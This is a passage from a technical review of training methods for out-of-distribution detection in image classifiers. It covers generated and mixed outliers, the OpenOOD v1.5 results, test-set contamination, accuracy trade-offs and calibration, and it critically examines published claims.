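A generator that has learned from ID images may produce more of them. When Lee and colleagues trained their GAN on handwritten digits, some of the outliers it generated looked like digits. *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows generated outliers recognisable as ships, cars and horses, all of which were ID classes. Training on these makes the network more likely to reject ID images. FPR95 rose with the share of such images among the outliers.

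Outliers made as feature vectors can have the same fault, and nobody can spot it by looking at them. *OVOR* (2024), which uses NPOS in a classifier that learns new classes over time, points out that NPOS can place outliers among the training features.

Selecting the generated images more carefully does not solve the problem, because only ID images are available to guide the selection. Zheng and colleagues instead use the generator to set up an artificial detection task in which they decide what counts as ID. A generator turns a short list of random numbers, the *latent vector*, into an image. They place one Gaussian distribution per class in the space of latent vectors. Vectors from the dense parts of these distributions produce "auxiliary ID" images, each labelled with the class of its Gaussian, and vectors from everywhere else produce "auxiliary OOD" images. An extra loss makes the generator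 preserve distances, so latent vectors that are far apart produce images that are far apart, and the two groups of images do not overlap.

The classifier then learns to separate the two groups while also learning from the real ID images. A supervised contrastive loss pulls together the features of auxiliary and real ID images of the same class. Once their features match, anything the network has separated from the auxiliary ID images is also separate from the real ones. This argument holds even if the auxiliary images do not look like their labels.

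This lowered the average FPR95 by 12.0 points on CIFAR-10, 18.3 on CIFAR-100 and 20.7 on ImageNet compared with an earlier method that generates outliers near the class boundaries. Part of the benefit may come from using one generator for both groups. If only the outliers are artificial, a network can recognise them by traces of the generator, which does not help with real photographs. But the supporting proof assumes that the network has already matched the features of real and auxiliary ID images and separated the auxiliary groups. The groups are also separate only as sets of pixel values. Both can contain horses, so the network may have to learn a distinction unrelated to familiarity.

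### Mixing the features of two classes

Another way to avoid familiar outliers is to mix images or features of different classes, since a mixture of a cat and a truck is neither. *BootOOD* mixes features. It picks two training images from different classes and combines their feature vectors as

$$h_{\text{mix}} = \lambda h_i + (1-\lambda) h_j$$

with a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The method starts from a network in a state of neural collapse, where the class means are at equal angles and at the same distance $m$ from the overall centre. A mixture of two of the $K$ means is then at a distance from the centre of

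$$m\sqrt{1 - 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\frac{K}{K-1}}$$

With ten classes and equal shares, this length is two thirds of $m$. Mixtures of classes thus have shorter feature vectors than real images when measured from the centre. *BootOOD* tries to use this difference for detection by training the network to place mixtures on four spherical shells inside the radius of the ID features. An extra output layer, needed only during training, predicts the shell, and another loss term turns the mixtures away from the class directions.

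The published algorithm does not quite match this explanation. It scales each mixture to length 1 before applying the losses, which removes much of the difference in length that the explanation relies on. It also picks the target shell at random, so a mixture contains no information about its shell and the extra layer cannot learn to predict it. The losses may still shape the features usefully, and detection on CIFAR-100 got worse without them, but the reason is unclear.

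On the near-OOD sets of OpenOOD, the reported AUROCs are 92.4% for CIFAR-10 using the norm of the features as the score, 83.1% for CIFAR-100 using the entropy of the class probabilities, and 84.2% for ImageNet-200 using the MSP. The choice of score matters a great deal, because the norm has an AUROC of only 43.1% on CIFAR-100. The paper describes choosing the score on ID validation images, but computing an AUROC requires OOD images, so it is unclear how a developer would repeat the choice. With the MSP for all three datasets, the AUROCs are 89.2%, 82.3% and 84.2%. Ding and colleagues measured 88.0%, 80.3% and 83.3% for ordinary networks of the same kind, so the gains with a fixed score are about 1 to 2 points.

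Some of the paper's comparisons are also unfair to other methods. *BootOOD* reports a near-OOD AUROC of 65.6% and an ID accuracy of 59.6% for LogitNorm on CIFAR-10, which suggests that training failed. Ding and colleagues measured an AUROC of 92.3% for LogitNorm on the same test sets, practically the same as *BootOOD*'s best result.

### Averaging ten images

Zhao, Cao and Lin's method, Learning from Cross-class Vicinity Distribution (LCVD), mixes the images themselves. It takes a training image $x_1$, adds $M-1$ other training images chosen at random, and averages them pixel by pixel:

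$$x' = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} x_m$$

By default $M = 10$, and the result is a blur in which no single object stands out. Zhao and colleagues assume that such an image belongs to none of the classes that went into it. They pick one of the $M$ labels at random, call it the *complementary label* $y'$, and fine-tune a finished classifier to reject it:

$$L = -\sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid x_i) - \sum_{j} \log\bigl(1 - p(y'_j \mid x'_j)\bigr)$$

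The penalty is 2.30 if the classifier gives the complementary label a probability of 0.9, and 0.11 if it gives 0.1. An earlier equation in the paper has a plus sign before the outlier term. This must be a mistake, because minimising that version would push the probability of the complementary label towards 1. The derivation and the algorithm are both consistent with the minus sign.

The loss encourages a uniform prediction only indirectly. If none of the ten images shows a dog, the classifier could give "dog" a probability of 1 without any penalty. To exploit this, it would have to identify the missing class from the blur. If it can't, every class is equally likely to be the complementary label, and the average penalty is lowest when all ten classes get a probability of 0.1. LCVD therefore has much the same goal as Outlier Exposure, but pursues it by training the classifier to reject one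 class at a time.

#### How many classes does an average contain?

Zhao and colleagues give a theorem that averaging up to 1,000 images will almost never include all the classes. The proof counts the ways to divide $M$ images into groups of the same class, ignoring which class is which, and treats them all as equally likely. By the same reasoning, three coin tosses would all come out alike half the time, because either all three match or two match and one differs. The correct answer is a quarter, since only two of the eight possible sequences are all alike.

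For independent draws from $K$ equally common classes, the probability of including all of them is

$$P = \sum_{j=0}^{K} (-1)^j \binom{K}{j}\left(1-\frac{j}{K}\right)^M$$

With ten classes, the probability that the images include every class is 0.04% for ten images, 21% for 20 and 99.97% for 100. The theorem is therefore wrong well before 1,000 images. The average number of different classes is $K\bigl(1-(1-1/K)^M\bigr)$, which is 6.5 for the default of ten images. The paper's method of counting makes four the most likely number.

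The mistake does not harm LCVD, which does not require any class to be missing from the average. If an average includes all ten classes equally, a uniform prediction is best even for a classifier that can identify every image in it.

In the experiments, detection improved as $M$ rose from 1 to 20, with little gain near 20. At $M = 1$, the "outlier" is an ordinary training image, and the classifier is trained to reject its correct label. The two terms of the loss then contradict each other, and their sum is lowest when the correct class has a probability of 0.5. Averages of more images are more reliably outliers but look less like real photographs. Averaging ten unrelated images cuts the contrast to about a third, so a network could learn to recognise the outliers by their greyness alone.

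#### The comparison with other methods

Zhao and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 with three ID datasets, the third of which was a set of ten ImageNet classes. The average AUROCs over eight OOD test sets, in percent, were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Ten ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched network, MSP | 78.7 | 92.7 | 75.1 |
| Outlier Exposure, with distorted ID images as outliers | 78.1 | 92.1 | 73.0 |
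| Lee and colleagues' GAN | 78.1 | 93.1 | 73.1 |
| CSI | 79.2 | 93.9 | 76.2 |
| SSD | 80.2 | 94.4 | 76.8 |
| LCVD, MSP | 82.4 | 95.8 | 78.6 |

LCVD is best on all three datasets, ahead of SSD by 1.4 to 2.2 points. It also improved the other five scores tested. For example, it raised the energy score's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 77.8% to 82.5%. ID accuracy stayed close to that of the untouched network. Making the outliers is fast, at about 71,000 small images per second, compared with 1,600 for the GAN.

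Zhao and colleagues compared only methods that use no outside data, so they tested Outlier Exposure with noise-distorted ID images as the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues had already found that such images make poor outliers, and the result doesn't show how well the method works with real ones. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD dataset, this version had an AUROC of 88.7%, compared with 89.8% for LCVD. Hendrycks and colleagues tested Outlier Exposure with real web images on the same pair of datasets and got 93.3%, although with a different network.

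A more serious problem with the CIFAR-10 average is that three of the eight "OOD" test sets contain only CIFAR-10 classes. One has only birds, one only dogs, and one only cats and dogs. Rejecting these pictures raises a detector's AUROC even when the classifier labels them correctly, because they come from another source. This may partly explain why all the CIFAR-10 averages are so low. LCVD also leads with house numbers as ID, where this problem does not arise.

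Zhao and colleagues also tested replacements for parts of the method on CIFAR-10. Rotated training images made the worst outliers, since a rotated dog is still a dog. Random noise was better, but not as good as averages. CSI does benefit from rotated copies, but it only has to tell them apart from upright ones, not reject their class. Fine-tuning worked slightly better than training from scratch, with an AUROC of 82.4% instead of 81.7%.

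The complementary labels beat four other kinds of label by about one point. The four included the original labels, a softened version of them and random probabilities, but not the uniform target of Outlier Exposure. The comparison therefore does not show whether training the classifier to reject one class at a time works better than training it to give equal probabilities on the same averaged images.

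## What comparisons on common benchmarks show

Most of the gains described so far come from the papers that introduced the methods. Those papers used different networks and test images, and their authors had more reason to tune the new method than its rivals. Zhang and colleagues removed many of these differences in version 1.5 of the OpenOOD benchmark, where they compared 20 post-hoc methods with 14 that change the training.

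### The controls in OpenOOD v1.5

For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for each method, normally for 100 epochs with the same optimiser settings, but they used any special settings that a method's inventors had published. They trained each network three times and averaged the results. Averaging matters because some methods vary widely between runs. For example, the far-OOD AUROC of MOS on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 5.9 points. On ImageNet-1K, they trained a ResNet-50 only once per method.

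Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures from 20 classes for tuning the CIFAR networks and 1,763 OpenImage-O pictures for tuning the ImageNet networks. They use the remaining pictures from both collections as test sets. Developers therefore cannot pick the setting that does best on the test images, though a method may still benefit from tuning on pictures from the same source. The auxiliary outliers also share no classes with the test images.

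The AUROCs in percent, with near-OOD before the slash and far-OOD after it, were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.64 / 92.96 | 80.18 / 82.40 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 78.20 / 80.58 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| Best of the 20 post-hoc methods | 90.64 / 93.48 | 81.05 / 82.92 | 83.69 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
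| LogitNorm | 92.33 / 96.74 | 78.47 / 81.53 | 82.66 / 93.04 | 74.62 / 91.54 |
| Rotation prediction | 92.68 / 96.62 | 76.43 / 88.40 | 81.59 / 92.56 | 76.52 / 90.00 |
| CIDER | 90.71 / 94.71 | 73.10 / 80.49 | 80.58 / 90.66 | 68.97 / 92.18 |
| VOS | 87.70 / 90.83 | 80.93 / 81.32 | 82.51 / 91.00 | – |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.82 / 96.00 | 88.30 / 81.41 | 84.84 / 89.02 | – |

ASH is a post-hoc method that sets most of the values in a late layer to zero before computing the energy score. The row for the best post-hoc method takes its results from six methods, each the best in at least one column.

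### Gains on small datasets, few on large ones

On CIFAR-10, retraining with LogitNorm or rotation prediction, neither of which needs outliers for training, beats the best post-hoc result by about 2 points on near-OOD images and 3 on far-OOD images.

On CIFAR-100, training methods excel only on far-OOD images, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that they excel on both small datasets. Rotation prediction scores 5.5 points higher than the best post-hoc method on those images, but almost 4 points lower than the MSP on near-OOD images. None of the ten training methods that don't use outliers beats the largest logit, a simple post-hoc score, on CIFAR-100's near-OOD images (81.05%). On ImageNet-200, none of the ten matches the MSP on near-OOD images.

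On ImageNet-1K, ASH has the best results on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. For far-OOD images, CIDER and LogitNorm improve on the MSP by 6 to 7 points, but applying ASH to an ordinary network improves on it by 10.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, on large datasets, changed losses may need larger networks or longer training. They also fine-tuned some of the ImageNet-1K networks for only 30 epochs, which may have limited these methods' results. But short fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because they trained the ImageNet-200 networks from scratch and saw no near-OOD gain there either.

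No single post-hoc method is best on every benchmark, and a developer has to choose one. ASH, the best on ImageNet-1K, is among the worst on CIFAR-10, where it is almost 13 points below the MSP for near-OOD images. Picking the best method in each column also favours the post-hoc group, because it contains twice as many methods as the group that trains without outliers.

In Huang and Li's own test on ImageNet-1K, MOS far outperformed the MSP, but this advantage did not appear in OpenOOD. On the same ID dataset, OpenOOD reports a far-OOD AUROC of 82.75% for MOS, lower than the MSP's 85.23%. The two experiments used different networks and partly different test sets, so the original result need not be wrong.

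### What the auxiliary outliers contributed

Outlier Exposure has the best near-OOD result on all three datasets where Zhang and colleagues tested it. The largest gain is on CIFAR-100, where it raises the AUROC from the MSP's 80.27% to 88.30%. They attribute this to the similarity between the outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. The outliers come from 597 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, but because both sets come from ImageNet, a network could learn to recognise shrunken ImageNet pictures in general. Most of the gain probably comes from Tiny ImageNet, since earlier experiments with CIFAR-100 classifiers found little or no benefit from outliers on CIFAR-10, the other near-OOD test set.

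This shortcut is not available on ImageNet-200, because the ID images and the outliers both come from ImageNet-1K. The near-OOD gain over the MSP shrinks to 1.5 points, and the far-OOD AUROC falls from 90.13% to 89.02%. The fall is small but several times the standard deviation between runs (0.09 and 0.18 points), so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Training with outliers did not always improve detection of near-OOD images. Of the four methods that used them, only Outlier Exposure beat the MSP on all three datasets. UDG, which Yang and colleagues designed for outlier pools that contain familiar images, reached only 74.30% on ImageNet-200.

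The ranking was very different when the pool did contain familiar images. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), Yang, Wang and colleagues used the entire Tiny ImageNet training set as outliers, including pictures of CIFAR classes. On CIFAR-10, UDG had AUROCs of 91.9% for near-OOD and 93.4% for far-OOD images, and Outlier Exposure only 76.4% and 75.2%. The Outlier Exposure network for CIFAR-100 classified just 51.4% of ID images correctly, compared with 77.1% for an ordinary network, so its training had evidently gone wrong. Yang, Wang and colleagues concluded that extra data seemed unnecessary, but noted that they had not tuned the other methods for such a pool. With the cleaner pool of version 1.5, Outlier Exposure's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 18 points higher than in the first version.

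Other results also changed between the versions. The energy score's result for CIFAR-100 with near-OOD images rose from 71.3% to 80.9%, although the method involves no retraining. The first version relied on a single run, and the second also corrected errors in the code. LogitNorm's CIFAR results hardly changed.

### Results since 2024

The figures in the table date from 2023 and 2024. In entries dated November 2025, Wizwand, a website that collects published results, still ranks Outlier Exposure first for near-OOD detection averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, with an AUROC of 89.32% against 85.39% for the next method. The 89.32% is exactly the average of the three OpenOOD v1.5 results, so it is an old measurement that no newer entry has beaten.

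Wizwand ranks Generalized ODIN first on far-OOD images with 91.17%, which is again the average of the older results. Rotation prediction has a higher average, 92.53%, in the same OpenOOD comparison, so the site appears to have left it out.

Newer methods have made modest progress on these test sets. AOE, the 2026 variant of Outlier Exposure that uses softer targets, averages 89.84% on near-OOD images, half a point more than the original. On ImageNet-1K, the 2025 method ELogitNorm does better than LogitNorm but worse than ASH applied to an ordinary network.

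### Four standard losses over five runs

In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) tested whether training with common alternatives to cross-entropy improves OOD detection, although these losses were designed for other purposes. They trained a ResNet-18 on three OpenOOD datasets, five times per loss, and chose the training settings by ID accuracy on validation images.

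*Prototype loss* learns a central point for each class and computes class probabilities from an image's squared distances to these points. A second term pulls each image towards its own point. *Triplet loss* compares an image $a$ with an image $p$ of the same class and an image $n$ of another class:

$$\ell = \max\bigl(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + 1\bigr)$$

where $d$ is the squared distance between their features. If $d(a,p)$ is 0.3 and $d(a,n)$ is 0.9, the loss is 0.4. It reaches zero once the image of the other class is farther away by at least 1.

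For each class, *average-precision loss* ranks the images in a batch by their score for that class. For each image in the class, it then computes the share of images ranked at or above it that are in the class. If the only two cat images in a batch rank first and third for "cat", the shares are 1 and 2/3. Their average is 0.83, so the loss is 1 − 0.83 = 0.17.

The AUROCs in percent, again for near-OOD and far-OOD images, were:

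| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.23 / 90.98 | 80.94 / 80.46 | 83.54 / 91.16 |
| Prototype | 87.87 / 91.28 | 79.95 / 79.85 | 80.78 / 89.73 |
| Triplet | 88.85 / 92.25 | 76.95 / 80.50 | 74.44 / 84.70 |
| Average precision | 88.80 / 92.34 | 79.32 / 77.68 | 82.47 / 90.54 |

Cross-entropy was the most consistent loss. The triplet and average-precision losses did slightly better on CIFAR-10, by at most 1.4 points, but cross-entropy led on ImageNet-200 and was best or practically tied for best on CIFAR-100. Triplet loss got much worse as the number of classes grew. Its in-distribution accuracy on ImageNet-200 was 68.12%, compared with 86.66% for cross-entropy. Genç and colleagues suggest that informative triplets are harder to find among many varied classes.

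They paired each loss with its own detection score, so the table does not isolate the effect of training. The triplet networks used the distance to the closest training image, the average-precision networks used the entropy of the class probabilities, and the other two used either entropy or the MSP, depending on validation results. The score can matter as much as the loss. Their cross-entropy networks had a far-OOD AUROC of 80.46% on CIFAR-100 with entropy, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 77.76% for similar networks with the MSP.

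The result also does not rule out gains from losses that make classes much tighter. Genç and colleagues chose the settings by ID accuracy, which gave the term that pulls images towards their prototype a weight of only 0.01 or 0.001. The loss therefore only weakly encouraged the prototype networks to form the compact classes that CIDER and PALM are designed to produce.

### A test on apple leaves

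Few comparisons use a practical task. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet to classify photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as showing one of four diseases. The dataset had 15,675 images, 8,527 of them for training. The OOD test sets contained images of cars, textures and flowers. The auxiliary outliers were 1,600 photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes.

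Earlier sections did not cover two of the methods. One replaces softmax with five separate yes-or-no outputs, so that all classes can have a low probability at once. The other, WOODS, learns from an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images. It is trained to reject as much of the mixture as possible while limiting how many known ID images it rejects and how much classification worsens.

Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy over the five classes. Along with the AUROCs, in percent, it was:

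| Method | Balanced accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, MSP | 93.4 | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Ordinary network, energy score | 93.4 | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs | 94.2 | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Outlier Exposure | 93.6 | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy margins | 92.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Extra class for outliers | 94.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
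| WOODS | 91.6 | 77.7 | 87.4 | 76.2 |

The gains are far larger than in OpenOOD, but the baseline, MSP, is exceptionally weak and does no better than guessing on cars and flowers. The paper also gives two different AUROCs for flowers, 41.5% in the results table and 58% in the text. They add up to almost 100%, as would happen if one of them had been calculated with the score reversed.

A better scoring method closes much of the gap without retraining. Using the distance to the five nearest training images, Shah got an AUROC of 81% on flowers with the ordinary network, almost as good as Outlier Exposure. After fine-tuning with energy margins, the same method gave 98%. With the scoring method held fixed, retraining therefore added about 17 points, rather than the 54 points implied by the table.

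The extra class, Outlier Exposure and energy margins were all trained with the same 1,600 images, and all three methods treated every one of those images as an outlier. Shah nevertheless calls only the extra class an approximate upper bound, because it uses labelled outliers. The training schedule may be a more important difference. Shah trained the network with the extra class from ImageNet weights, with outliers present throughout, but fine-tuned the other two from a finished apple-leaf classifier at a low learning rate. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' controlled comparison on CIFAR, an extra class and a uniform target had performed about equally well.

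The near-perfect scores also reflect an easy task, since all the leaf photographs come from one collection and none of the out-of-distribution test images do. A harder and more useful test would use apple leaves with a disease that is not among the classifier's classes. The rarer classes that Shah removed from the original dataset might have served this purpose.

The study is most useful for showing what can go wrong in training. Outlier Exposure did not converge when Shah trained it from scratch, although Hendrycks and colleagues had found training from scratch better on CIFAR. When the outlier loss had too much weight and the learning rate was high, the network gave nearly uniform predictions for apple leaves as well as for outliers. In WOODS, a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts automatically grew above 20, and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Shah fixed this by capping the weight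 at 5 and using a much lower learning rate for the constraints. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

### Why the original papers report larger gains

An undertrained baseline leaves more room for improvement. For example, NPOS lost its large lead over the MSP when the Dream-OOD paper compared it with a more accurate ordinary network.

For *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) deliberately trained strong ordinary networks. Their CIFAR-10 network had an ID accuracy of 95.5%, and its energy score had an average AUROC of 94.5% over six far-OOD test sets. Adding ReAct, which had helped in other papers, lowered this to 93.5%. LogitNorm's gain on similar test sets would be 2.4 points over this network, compared with 5.3 over Wei and colleagues' own baseline, though the architectures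 differ.

Tuning on the test images inflates results even when the setting has no real effect. Suppose a researcher tries five equally good settings and the results vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the five will be about 2.3 points above the average, and a paper that reports only this one will appear to show progress. Methods that are sensitive to one setting, such as NPOS and PID, can gain more from this tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that several well-known papers had trained or tuned on test OOD data. They also surveyed more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of test sets, which also lets authors pick favourable ones.

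Some test sets contain traces of their preparation, such as the visible resizing artefacts in LSUN-R and TIN-R, the two collections of shrunken pictures that OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out. A network can flag such pictures from the artefacts alone, so a training method that makes it more sensitive to fine patterns will seem to detect unfamiliar objects. PALM's uneven results on two sets of shrunken ImageNet pictures are probably an example.

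### Familiar objects in the OOD test sets

An OOD test set can also contain images that are not OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the usual test sets for ImageNet-1K and counted those that showed an object from one of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes. These made up 59.5% of the images from Places, 41.6% from SSB-hard, 25.6% from Textures, 4.9% from OpenImage-O and 2.5% of the plant pictures from iNaturalist. Sometimes the classes overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the picture happens to include an object from an ImageNet class, such as a zebra in a picture labelled "striped".

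These images make detectors look worse than they are. If a share $c$ of the test set is really ID and scores like any other ID image, a detector with a true AUROC of $A$ gets a measured AUROC of

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,A + \frac{c}{2}$$

For SSB-hard, with $c = 0.416$, a perfect detector would reach only 79.2%, and a true gain of 10 points would shrink to 5.8. A detector could exceed this limit, because an image whose ID object is small or partly hidden may get a lower score than an ordinary ID image. SSB-hard is one of the two near-OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5, so this contamination may partly explain why near-OOD gains look so small there.

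The errors affect good detectors most. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and this counted as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 labelled the picture a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that it counted as a correct rejection. Removing the images containing ImageNet classes from the Places sample lowered the transformer's FPR95 by 19.6 points with the MSP and by 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis score. Contamination therefore tends to hide real progress, and it may also raise the score of a training method that merely makes the network less confident about cluttered scenes.

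Their replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 images from 64 classes, and they checked every image for ImageNet objects. OpenOOD v1.5 uses it as the other near-OOD test set. Even on these clean images, many post-hoc methods did not consistently improve on the MSP across architectures. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger hand-checked alternative, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes.

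### Outlier Exposure on larger datasets

Training outliers that resemble the OOD test images can make a method look more general than it is. In Wang and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-10 as ID, Outlier Exposure raised the average AUROC with the MSP from 93.4% to 98.6%. They then found that the largest activation in the network's last block had much the same distribution for the 300,000 small pictures used as outliers as for the OOD test images. One number per image is weak evidence that the two groups look alike, but the finding is consistent with the OpenOOD results on CIFAR-100.

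They next trained ResNet-50 networks on larger photographs, with scenes from Places or web pictures from a collection called YFCC15M as outliers. The ID sets were ImageNet-1K and three narrow collections of birds, cars and aircraft. The OOD images came from other classes of the same kind, in an easier and a harder group. With the largest logit as the score, the AUROCs in percent were:

| ID dataset | Cross-entropy: easy / hard | Outliers from Places: easy / hard | Outliers from YFCC15M: easy / hard |
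|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 80.28 / 75.05 | 82.42 / 75.58 | 79.37 / 72.55 |
| Birds | 88.29 / 79.33 | 79.16 / 73.83 | 75.19 / 70.28 |
| Cars | 94.03 / 82.24 | 91.02 / 78.69 | 84.03 / 71.34 |
| Aircraft | 90.65 / 82.55 | 88.38 / 79.19 | 74.20 / 66.63 |

Averaged over the eight tests, ordinary training reached 84.1%, Outlier Exposure with scenes 81.0% and Outlier Exposure with web pictures 74.2%. (The paper gives 80.8% and 71.1% for the last two, which do not match its individual results.) Only the ImageNet-1K network improved, and only with scenes as outliers. Its OOD tests used the easy and hard versions of SSB, where Bitterwolf and colleagues found familiar objects in 53.4% and 41.6% of the images, so the true gain may be somewhat larger.

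The failure on birds, cars and aircraft is probably due to the choice of outliers. Scenes are too easy, because a network can separate birds from landscapes without learning how bird species differ. The web pictures probably include some of the same types of birds, cars and aircraft that the network is learning to classify, which gives it contradictory targets. A developer who wants to detect an unlisted type of aircraft would need outliers that show other aircraft, and Wang and colleagues found suitable outliers hard to obtain at this scale.

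## Costs in accuracy, calibration and computation, and the choice of score

Better detection is worth little if the classifier mislabels more in-distribution images, produces misleading probabilities or runs too slowly. Retraining also changes the features and logits, so a detection score that works well on an ordinary network may work badly on the retrained one.

### Accuracy on familiar images

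OpenOOD v1.5 gives the ID accuracy of 12 of its 14 training methods. The other two, CIDER and NPOS, train only the features, so a developer has to add a classification layer afterwards. The ID accuracies of eight methods, in percent, were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.06 | 77.25 | 86.37 | 76.18 |
| LogitNorm | 94.30 | 76.34 | 86.04 | 76.45 |
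| Rotation prediction | 95.35 | 76.03 | 86.37 | 76.55 |
| Generalized ODIN | 94.70 | 74.46 | 84.56 | 74.85 |
| MOS | 94.83 | 76.98 | 85.60 | 72.81 |
| VOS | 94.31 | 77.20 | 86.23 | – |
| CSI | 91.16 | 61.60 | – | – |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.63 | 76.84 | 85.82 | – |
| UDG | 92.36 | 71.54 | 68.11 | – |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most training methods lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. This is true of 26 of the 41 combinations of method and dataset, but on CIFAR-100 seven of the twelve methods lose more. Even a small loss can matter when accuracy is high. LogitNorm's loss of 0.76 points on CIFAR-10 raises the share of misclassified images from 4.94% to 5.70%, or about 15% more mistakes.

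The largest drops in accuracy look like failed training rather than a trade-off for better detection. CSI lost almost 16 points on CIFAR-100, and its far-OOD AUROC there was only 66.31%, against 77.76% for the MSP of an ordinary network. UDG lost 18 points on ImageNet-200 and also detected OOD images worse than the MSP. UDG's design may explain its result. It assigns ID labels to some images in the outlier pool, which makes sense if the pool contains images from the ID classes. The pool in this test contained none, so every ID label it assigned was wrong.

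Longer training can recover some of the lost accuracy. Ding and colleagues trained networks with three losses for the usual number of epochs (100 for CIFAR, 90 for ImageNet-200) and for 200 epochs. The ID accuracies in percent were:

| Loss | CIFAR-10: usual / 200 | CIFAR-100: usual / 200 | ImageNet-200: usual / 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.06 / 95.10 | 77.25 / 77.47 | 86.37 / 86.58 |
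| LogitNorm | 94.30 / 94.83 | 76.34 / 76.06 | 86.04 / 86.41 |
| ELogitNorm | 94.47 / 95.11 | 76.67 / 77.37 | 86.39 / 87.12 |

With 200 epochs of training, ELogitNorm has almost the same accuracy as cross-entropy on both CIFAR datasets and is half a point more accurate on ImageNet-200. LogitNorm's accuracy deficit shrinks on two datasets but grows from 0.9 to 1.4 points on CIFAR-100. The smallest differences mean little, since the accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks has a standard deviation of 0.30 points between runs. Ding and colleagues' main detection results come from the shorter training, so those results do not show whether the more accurate networks trained for 200 epochs detect OOD images equally well.

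### Calibration

A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the predictions it makes with 90% confidence, for example, 90% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts the $N$ test images into $B$ bins by confidence and compares the accuracy of each bin with its average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

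where $n_b$ is the number of images in bin $b$. Suppose a classifier labels 300 images with 99% confidence and gets 297 right, and labels another 100 with 90% confidence and gets 80 right. The first bin has no gap and the second has a gap of 10 points, so the ECE is a quarter of 10, or 2.5%.

The ECE of a network trained with LogitNorm depends heavily on what happens to its logits at test time. Ding and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each loss. They computed the probabilities from the raw logits, from logits divided by their norm and the temperature (as in LogitNorm), and from logits divided by the average distance to the decision boundaries (as in ELogitNorm). With 15 bins, the ECE in percent was:

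| Scaling at test time | Trained with cross-entropy | Trained with LogitNorm | Trained with ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw logits) | 3.3 | 58.7 | 26.7 |
| As in LogitNorm | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| As in ELogitNorm | 23.3 | 52.3 | 1.8 |

Each network is best calibrated with the scaling it had in training. The 58.7% calibration error results from LogitNorm's small logits. At the average norm of 1.48 that Wei and colleagues measured, a network with ten classes can give any one class a probability of at most 35%. A network that is right 94% of the time but only 35% confident has a calibration error of 59%. Its confidence is far too low, whereas ordinary networks tend to be overconfident.

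The raw logits can still rank images well, but a person who reads "35%" next to a correct diagnosis will trust it too little. With LogitNorm, a developer should therefore use the normalised logits to report confidence in the label, but the raw ones to decide whether to reject an image, because dividing by the norm removes the differences in logit vector length that help detection.

In Ding and colleagues' table, ELogitNorm has the lowest ECE overall, at 1.8%. However, cross-entropy has a lower ECE than ELogitNorm with raw logits, and LogitNorm has a slightly lower one with its own scaling, so their statement that ELogitNorm has the lowest ECE whatever the scaling is incorrect.

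The comparison omits *temperature scaling*, which divides all logits by one constant chosen on ID validation images. This method needs no retraining and leaves the predicted classes unchanged. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-1K, it also raised the MSP's AUROC from 76.02% to 77.14% on near-OOD images and from 85.23% to 87.56% on far-OOD images. The ECE covers only ID images, so a low value does not guarantee low confidence on OOD images.

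### Training time, running time and storage

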